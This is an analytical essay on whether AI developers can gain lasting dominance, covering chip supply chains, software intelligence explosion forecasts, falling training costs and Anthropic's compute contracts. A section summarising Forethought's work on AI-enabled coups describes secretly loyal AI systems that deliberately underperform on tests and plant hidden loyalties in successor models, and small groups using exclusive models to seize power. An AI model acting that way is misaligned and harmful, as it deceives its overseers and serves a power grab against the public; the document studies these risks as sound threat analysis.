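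Exclusive contracts could take that choice away. Patel mentions that the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an especially fast version of GPT-5.6. This puts other traders at a disadvantage but doesn't shut them out, since they can use slower models. A cloud company could do more harm by promising all its spare chips to one developer. Cloud companies that build their own models or own part of a developer have a reason to do this, because they gain when rival developers run short of chips.

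A merger removes a competitor permanently. In the simple model above, a merger that cut the number of equal firms from four to three would raise the share of revenue each keeps after variable costs from 25% to 33%. Companies can also become less independent without merging, through investments and partnerships too small to fall under the usual merger rules. INET therefore wants antitrust authorities to examine those deals too.

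Firms can also collude by agreeing on prices or on whom to serve, and this is easier when there are few of them. Suppose equal firms with identical products agree to charge a high price. A firm that secretly undercuts the others wins the whole market for a year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody makes a profit. Two firms will keep the agreement if each values a dollar of next year's profit at 50 cents or more today. With ten firms, the threshold rises to 90 cents. AI developers would find such an agreement harder to maintain than the firms in this example, because they release new models every few months and a company about to take the lead has little reason to protect its rivals' profits.

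A shortage can keep prices high even without an agreement between developers. A developer whose chips are all in use gains nothing from undercutting its rivals, because it could not serve the customers it won. This may help explain why margins were close to zero in 2024 but large by 2026. Margins should shrink if new data centres catch up with demand. Until then, customers pay more but can still choose between sellers.

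## The view that better software could escape the hardware limit

A developer could pull away from its rivals by getting more out of the chips it already has, whereas both views so far assume that it needs more chips. If AI systems become able to do AI research themselves, one company's software might improve so fast that a lead of a few months became enormous before its suppliers, investors or government could react.

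Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better software could plausibly overcome the hardware limit. They define software as almost everything besides hardware that affects a model's abilities, including training methods, training data and the programs that let a model use tools. They imagine a company that builds AI able to do all the work of its human researchers but never gets another chip. If progress still kept accelerating, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

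### How the loop works

A developer needs far more compute to train a model than to run one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model in 2025 could then use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. If the copies are good researchers, they find methods that let the same chips run more copies, or smarter ones. Those copies then look for further improvements.

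Ten million copies may do less research than ten million experts would. If each copy has to work for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, together they do the work of only a few thousand experts.

The loop also speeds up only if good ideas don't become too hard to find. Eth and Davidson show this with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

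| | Papers per doubling | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the last row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months. Real software would eventually reach a physical limit, but nobody knows how far away it is.

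Eth and Davidson measure the strength of the loop by r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the simplest version, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Suppose the first takes a month. If r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and about 8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even with progress slowing like this, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare to the recent yearly pace of AI progress from all sources, including new hardware.

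Eth and Davidson estimate from past data that r is between 1 and 4. But researchers had more compute every year during that period, and the extra experiments may explain some of the software improvements. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They don't lower it further because more efficient software also lets experiments use less compute, and because small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its compute.

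Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could finish a run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson works at Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 40% chance that they would produce three years of progress in four months. The chance of more than ten years of progress in less than one year is about 20%. A year of progress means the combined gains from hardware and software in a year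 at recent rates. Because software accounts for half of recent progress in the simulation, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

These probabilities apply only once a company has AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They are not estimates of when that will happen. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. On the other hand, it keeps the number of chips fixed, although a real company would probably keep buying more.

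The most important input is how much faster software would improve as soon as the AI researchers started work. The simulation uses a range from 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. One source for this range was a survey of five human AI researchers, whose answers implied a tenfold speed-up when they estimated the total directly and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated its causes separately. The range gives about a 60% chance of at least a sixfold initial speed-up, which would produce the three years of progress without any further acceleration. The 60% figure therefore depends largely on a guess about the initial speed-up. Acceleration matters more over four months, because only about 21% of the range would be fast enough at a constant pace.

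Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. It starts from an estimate of 1.4 from research on image recognition. It roughly triples this, to 4, because better training also produces more capable models and because developers can improve a model after its main training. It then cuts the figure by 70%, mostly because the company's hardware would stay the same and because the easier discoveries would be gone by 2030. Small changes to any of these adjustments could move the median below 1.

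Estimates of how far software could improve are even more speculative. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and that training the first AI researcher would take 10²⁸, so software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. It then adds guesses about how much better than people a machine could learn, for instance from better teaching material. The resulting estimates range from a 10⁶-fold to a 10¹⁶-fold improvement. Forethought puts little faith in the specific numbers but trusts the broader conclusion that progress could easily be three times as fast for a year but almost certainly not 30 times as fast, unless someone finds a radically new approach.

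### How a six-month lead could grow

Suppose two developers improve their models at the same pace and one is six months ahead. The leader automates its research and starts improving ten times as fast. Its rival continues at the old pace, so it takes six months to reach the point where the leader sped up. The table measures progress in months at the old pace, counted from the rival's starting position.

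| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 3 | 33 |
| 6 | 66 | 6 | 60 |

After six months, the leader is five years of ordinary progress ahead. By Forethought's count, six years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. If the rival then speeds up tenfold too, it still reaches each new level six months after the leader, but the leader can do ten times as much in those six months.

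The gap would be smaller if only software research sped up. If software accounts for half of ordinary progress and both companies keep adding chips at the usual rate, making software research ten times as fast makes the leader 5.5 times as fast overall, and the gap after six months is 33 months. Leaks would also narrow the gap. In the original example, a rival that learned the leader's methods after two months and matched its pace from then on would stay 24 months behind. It would catch up if the leader ran out of improvements to find.

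### From a lead to a seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why a developer with a much better model might not share it with everyone, and how a few people could use the model to take over a country.

1. One project automates AI research first and gets far ahead of the others.
2. It keeps its most capable models to itself. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they could withhold skills such as hacking or weapons design for longer on safety grounds.
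3. AI systems replace the human researchers, who no longer need access. Executives, or officials who oversee the project, demand unrestricted use for themselves.
4. This small group uses the models to build weapons in secret, break into military systems or outmanoeuvre political opponents.

Exclusive access of this kind is one of three risk factors that Forethought describes. Another is that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Even dictators now depend on people who might refuse an order, and replacing those people could remove that check. The third is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an army or a government while working for someone else. An executive could have each generation of models build the same hidden loyalty into the next, until one helped design military equipment.

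Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. A head of state could ask the best model how to get loyal machines into the army, and a developer could hide loyalties that auditors with weaker models would miss.

A coup doesn't require control of the whole army. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that plotters mainly have to convince other soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. He thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of an automated army were loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during the crisis.

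Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thinks its most obvious use would be to get loyal AI systems into the armed forces and other institutions. This would be harder for a company than for a president. A company would have to hide the loyalty from tests that might be invented years later, and plant it in hundreds of different military systems while security staff were already looking for foreign spies. A president could give the order openly and claim authority as commander-in-chief. A company's path to power is therefore weakest at the last step, after it has gained its technical lead.

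### Why suppliers might act too late

On the reassuring view, suppliers, investors and rivals keep a developer in check because it needs what they have. A software lead could weaken all three checks without giving the developer any control over the supply of chips. If suppliers refused it chips or investors refused it money, it might still make years' worth of progress on its existing chips in the time it would have taken to open its next data centre. Rivals could buy the same chips and still lack the new methods.

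These outsiders also need to know that something has changed. When Forethought wrote about coups in April 2025, developers had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. A growing stock of chips is easier to notice than a better training method. For the same reason, Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on the amount of hardware could quickly become outdated.

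Some checks would remain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and an owner can switch off a customer's machines much faster than a rival can build new ones. The owner would need to learn of the danger in time and be willing to lose the customer, or a government would have to order it to act. A developer would also gain little by moving chips from customers to research. On Downing's estimate of how Anthropic divides its compute, moving all the capacity that serves customers would increase its research compute by less than half. Customers would also notice at once.

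### Assumptions open to doubt

The first assumption is that AI can do all of the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest had to wait for them, progress could never become more than ten times as fast, no matter how many copies of the AI the company ran. Choosing which experiments to run may remain human work for a long time.

The forecast also depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and Forethought sets it to 1. In its median case, quadrupling research labour then doubles the overall research input, even with no more compute for experiments, and adding labour never stops helping. If the value were well below 1, the AI researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for results. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would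 improve algorithms more than tenfold, while Forethought expects an improvement of a thousandfold or more.

The methods behind the lead also have to stay secret, which would be difficult if Hanson was right about how easily ideas leak. Automation would leave fewer employees who could take a new method to a competitor, but a rival six months behind might find the same method independently, especially if its own AI systems were nearly good enough to automate research. The developer must also decide whether to sell access to its best model, which would bring in money for more chips but let rivals use the model for their own research and train on its outputs.

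## The view that no lead lasts because capability gets cheaper

The fourth view is that no developer can control access to a capability for long. Better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of any given level of capability, so a rival can soon afford to match the model the leader is withholding today. Even if the leader stayed ahead for decades, others might not be much worse off without its latest model.

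MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson work this idea out mathematically in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). They argue that "meek" models, trained or run on small budgets, will end up almost as good as the best ones, even if the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially.

### A rich leader and a poor follower

The argument starts from a scaling law for language models, in which C is the training compute in FLOP:

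loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Ten times the compute cuts the other term, the avoidable loss, by 30%.

The follower spends $1,000 on every training run, and the leader starts with the same budget. At first, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year a dollar then buys 1.4 times as much computing, and better algorithms have the same effect as 2.8 times as much compute. Both developers get these improvements, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends about 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the gap between their losses is roughly:

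gap = 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

| Years | Leader's budget per run | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years (ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)). It then shrinks because the leader has already removed most of its avoidable loss, while the follower keeps improving. By year 15, the leader would be spending about $200 billion on a single run for an advantage of 0.03. Under an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks in year nine or ten instead.

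The gap closes only because the follower also benefits from better hardware and algorithms. If these stopped improving for the follower, its avoidable loss would stay at 0.85 and the gap would widen towards that figure. This part of the model would not hold if the leader kept its methods secret, as in a software intelligence explosion.

On these assumptions, a follower with a fixed budget also falls further behind in time. It reaches the leader's year-5 level in year 10 and the leader's year-10 level in year 19. The difference in loss becomes small, but how reassuring that is depends largely on whether a small difference in loss is also a small difference in what a model can do.

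The follower's remaining disadvantage may still matter. By year 10 its avoidable loss is only 0.09 higher than the leader's, but that makes it about seven times as large. If, purely for illustration, the rate of mistakes is proportional to avoidable loss and the follower makes one mistake in every 100 steps, the leader makes one in about 720. On a 200-step job that tolerates no mistakes, the follower would then succeed 13% of the time and the leader 76%.

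Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence that models with lower loss are more capable. They converted losses into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and again found a gap that widens and then closes. But when a task required up to five correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer. They also acknowledge that models with similar losses can differ in rare skills. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few pieces of text that contain sums, but learning them barely changes its average loss.

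Gundlach and colleagues' model describes AI systems that imitate human text. Developers now also train systems on synthetic data and by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for solving problems. Such a system could keep learning skills that no human text contains, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result would still hold.

Most people will never train a model and only want to use a good one, and for them the gap closes faster. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times as large, which the standard recipe trains with 100 times the compute. A user with a fixed budget can therefore eventually afford the best model there is, if its owner is willing to sell access.

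The empirical evidence supports the result for users better than the result for developers. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and found that the two groups' scores on a harder version of MMLU had converged quickly. Their comparison for training, which had to use model size as a rough substitute for training compute, was inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

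### Measuring how fast capability gets cheaper

The 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It counted only gains in pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Newer models score higher partly because they use more compute. To measure that effect, the researchers compared Meta's Llama models within each of three generations, because models of the same generation share data and methods but differ in compute. They attributed the rest of the frontier's yearly improvement to algorithms, including better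 data.

The estimate is based on 12 Llama models. Taken separately, the three generations give estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold improvement, and the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold. The share of progress attributed to algorithms rises when extra compute seems to help less, as it did in the newest generation.

The other estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found. In its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took a range of test scores and tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each one. The median rate of decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

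Some of Scher's trend lines are based on only two or three models, and the estimates for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on Ho and colleagues' paper, suspected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests and because newer models do more of their computing while answering. But he agreed that threefold was too low.

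The two estimates also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute anyone needs to repeat what someone has already done. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's outputs, and the stronger model's compute isn't counted in the follower's total. Ho and colleagues left out models that they knew had been trained on a stronger model's outputs. Catch-up is the better measure of how long a gatekeeper's lead will last, but some of it is possible only because the leader lets others use its model.

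Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included. He gives an 80% chance that the decline is between twofold and fiftyfold. He suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data.

The last column of the table converts each central estimate into a waiting time, assuming the follower's compute stays the same and the follower gets the full benefit of new methods.

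| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for a given capability | Range | Months until a developer with a tenth of the compute matches today's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 15 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 12 |
| MIRI (Scher's guess) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 |

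At twofold a year, the low end of the last two ranges, the wait would be 40 months. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would wait twice as long in every case. The evidence therefore supports a delay of between several months and a few years, which is too wide to establish whether a gatekeeper has time to do lasting harm.

Customers care more about the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run whole tests on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on a set of graduate-level science questions and about 12-fold on competition mathematics. On a software engineering test it fell nearly 5-fold, but the data were so sparse that the price could have not fallen at all.

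Earlier studies found price declines of up to 1,000-fold a year, partly because they measured the price per token, and newer models often produce many more tokens before they answer. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any cloud company can offer, so sellers have little room for a markup. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found an algorithmic improvement of about threefold a year.

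Although matching the previous year's best performance became cheaper over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was best rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, only people and organisations with large budgets may be able to use the best models.

Cheaper capability also helps the leader. If a method makes models ten times cheaper to run, a company with 100 times as many chips as its rival can still run 100 times as many copies. The rival's copies may be just as clever, but the leader will get far more done on work that many copies can share, such as searching software for weaknesses.

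### Improvements that need large scale

A new method may not save everyone the same share of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Most innovations made training less than twice as efficient. Together they made it about eight times as efficient as training an LSTM, the network most language models used before the transformer replaced it around 2017.

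The switch to the transformer stood out because its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and from a later rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

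Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also worked on this paper, which undermines their model's assumption that the leader and the follower both get the same 2.8-fold gain each year. A 20-fold gain over ten years is only about 1.35-fold a year. If the follower improved at that rate, the gap in loss would peak at 0.41 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it would be 0.30 instead of 0.09. That overstates the problem, because $1,000 buys ten thousand times more compute than the tiny run used. The true figure is probably in between, which would leave small developers further behind than the original model does.

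This finding is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found the same effect negligible in data on past models. The new experiments tested for it directly, but Ho points out that they were very small and that the headline result extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. He adds that in the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

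*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers were building large models. If so, developers with little compute might find methods that suit small models once enough of them looked.

### How briefly any one model leads

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, which can be used to track how long each model leads. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted about three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the end of June 2026. The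 median model led for about seven weeks.

A company can stay ahead by replacing its best model with a better one, so these figures exaggerate how quickly companies lose the lead. But the companies are also close together. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the ten models were within about four months of progress of each other. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which compiles a different index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

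This is strong evidence that no single company has been able to keep the best publicly available model to itself. It is much weaker evidence that power is widely spread, because the companies that have taken the lead from one another are few and very rich. One government could also regulate all of them, because every model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind over that period.

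A seven-month delay also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At those rates, the seven-month gap grew from about 5 points to about 9. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a lead that a developer kept inside the company.

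For many purposes a model that is seven months old will do. A hospital that wants help with its paperwork can wait, or use last year's model at a fraction of the price. But two trading firms, or a hacker and the bank he is attacking, need to beat each other. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare this to a running race, in which a tiny difference in speed decides who wins. They think a developer with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away in such contests, at least until it approached perfect play.

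They also see a danger in the years before the gap closes. They call this period a "governance window" because a few trustworthy organisations could use it to learn how to handle powerful models before everyone has them, but a small group could also use it to accumulate power. If that group used its lead to gain lasting control of something else, such as an army or a market, the later spread of cheap models would not undo that control.

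### If followers need little hardware

The view that scarce inputs keep every developer in check is in tension with the view that capability soon gets cheap, though both are reassuring. If advanced AI needs enormous amounts of hardware, chip suppliers can restrain a developer, but small rivals can't catch up with it. If rivals can catch up using little hardware, a supplier's refusal to sell chips matters less, both to them and to a developer that someone is trying to stop. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson similarly doubt that export controls on chips, or rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, can keep powerful AI from spreading.

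Both views can be right about different models. Building the best model of the day takes more hardware every year, while matching the best model of two years ago takes much less. A hardware supplier can therefore constrain the leader, and followers can provide a substitute for anyone who can make do with an older model. Neither check protects people who need the newest model if suppliers are willing to keep selling to the leader.

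## Who controls the chips and who pays for them

A supplier can restrain a leading developer only if it can refuse a sale and has a reason to. Both vary along the supply chain for computing power. Several companies in that chain also own shares in the developers they supply, lend them money or compete with them.

### From lithography machines to electricity

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon using ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but a customer would have to redesign its chip substantially before either could make it. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

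Developers have more choice among chip designs. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to divide its work among Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. Anthropic can therefore move work away from a designer that raises prices. But TSMC makes all four kinds of chip, so this flexibility would not help if TSMC's factories stopped.

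The table gives a rough comparison of the links in the chain.

| Link | Main suppliers | What a customer could do instead | When a refusal would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Nothing comparable | Slowly, because installed machines keep working |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Redesign the chip for Samsung or Intel | Within months, as stocks run out |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Buy from the other two, if they have any to spare | Within months |
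| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Adapt software to another chip | At the next order |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, smaller cloud companies | Move to another company with free capacity | Almost at once |
| Electricity | Utilities, makers of generators | Generate power on site | When a new data centre is due to open |

The companies near the top of this table are the hardest to replace, but they can't easily single out one developer. ASML sells to chip factories, and TSMC sells mainly to chip designers. If TSMC stopped making Nvidia's chips, everyone who buys from Nvidia would suffer. Chip designers and cloud companies deal with developers directly, so they can turn one away and keep serving the rest. A government can also make the companies near the top selective by forbidding sales to particular countries or companies.

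Electricity is mainly a limit on new data centres. In June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. A developer can also buy its own generators. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report of a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify the report.

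### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is based on who acquired chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which only roughly indicate how well a chip does a particular job, and the data omit some owners.

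Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and nearly three times as many as OpenAI used. But a company that owns chips may not use them to build frontier models. Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers, and both Google and Meta use large numbers to choose the content and ads people see. Epoch AI also estimated how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is SpaceX's AI business.

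| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models. The evidence for Anthropic includes an internal OpenAI memo estimating Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI had to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses, so the ranges for those two companies are wide. Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

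The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but this depends on how quickly data centres install new chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, some of which were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and they used 51%.

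Smaller developers and people running open-weight models probably account for much of the rest. Other chips run systems for making images, controlling robots or studying biology. A newcomer could rent some of this capacity by outbidding the current users, so the five developers had not come close to buying up the world's supply.

### How fast two developers could take over the supply

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled that year, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling it every year while the total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five.

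The same assumptions give the share of new chips that the two developers would have to obtain each year, if nobody retired old ones. The table sets the world's starting stock of chips to 100.

| Year | World stock | Two developers' stock | Their share of the stock | Their share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
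| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year they would need 126% of the new chips, which is impossible. In Patel's most aggressive forecast, OpenAI and Anthropic take more than 70% of new capacity in the third year, sooner than in this illustration.

Other chip owners could stop the trend well before the chips ran out. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and run their own frontier labs. If their share stayed the same and they kept all of it for themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic could use at most two thirds of the total.

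Money is another limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and absorbed most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Once the leading developers have little capacity left to take from others, their compute can grow only as fast as total AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its investment every year to keep quadrupling that total. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $16 trillion in 2031, around 15% of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

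Slower growth in compute would not take away a lead the two developers already had, because everyone else's compute would grow more slowly too.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's share offering in autumn 2026 shows in unusual detail how much a developer depends on others. In its registration statement, which Forlini quotes, the company says its work requires "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". By 10 November it had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030. Much of the rest runs to 2045.

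News outlets published lower totals in October because the first public version of the filing left the sum blank. Fortune added up contracts worth $542 billion to $567 billion, while MarketWatch counted as much as $807 billion, including spending that Anthropic might never have to make.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out which agreements Anthropic can leave. The newsletter article credits a bot as co-author, but its amounts for Amazon and SpaceXAI match those in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

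| Agreement | Spending | Period | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
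| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| More capacity using Google's TPUs, from several providers | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, deployment and price |

Anthropic owes Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum payments totaling $269.4 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. An earlier draft of the filing gave lower figures for two of these contracts, $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The report also lists up to $86 billion for chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

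Long contracts make it harder for a supplier to withdraw, which weakens the idea that suppliers can restrain a developer whenever they like. The SpaceXAI agreements offer Anthropic much less security, because either company can cancel with three months' notice. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $18.6 billion every six months, which is twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. SpaceXAI, which builds a competing model, could therefore withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power.

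Google is even more important to Anthropic. Through the cloud agreement and the later TPU capacity, it provides the data centres or designs the chips for roughly $240–265 billion of planned spending. Google also competes with Anthropic, as do Amazon and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that all three sell computing power to Anthropic and resell its Claude models to their own customers.

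The registration statement warns that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also learn from Anthropic's orders how its business is developing and use that to compete with it. American companies have to list such risks before selling shares, so the warning shows only that Anthropic's lawyers thought this could happen, not that a cloud company has held back capacity to weaken Anthropic.

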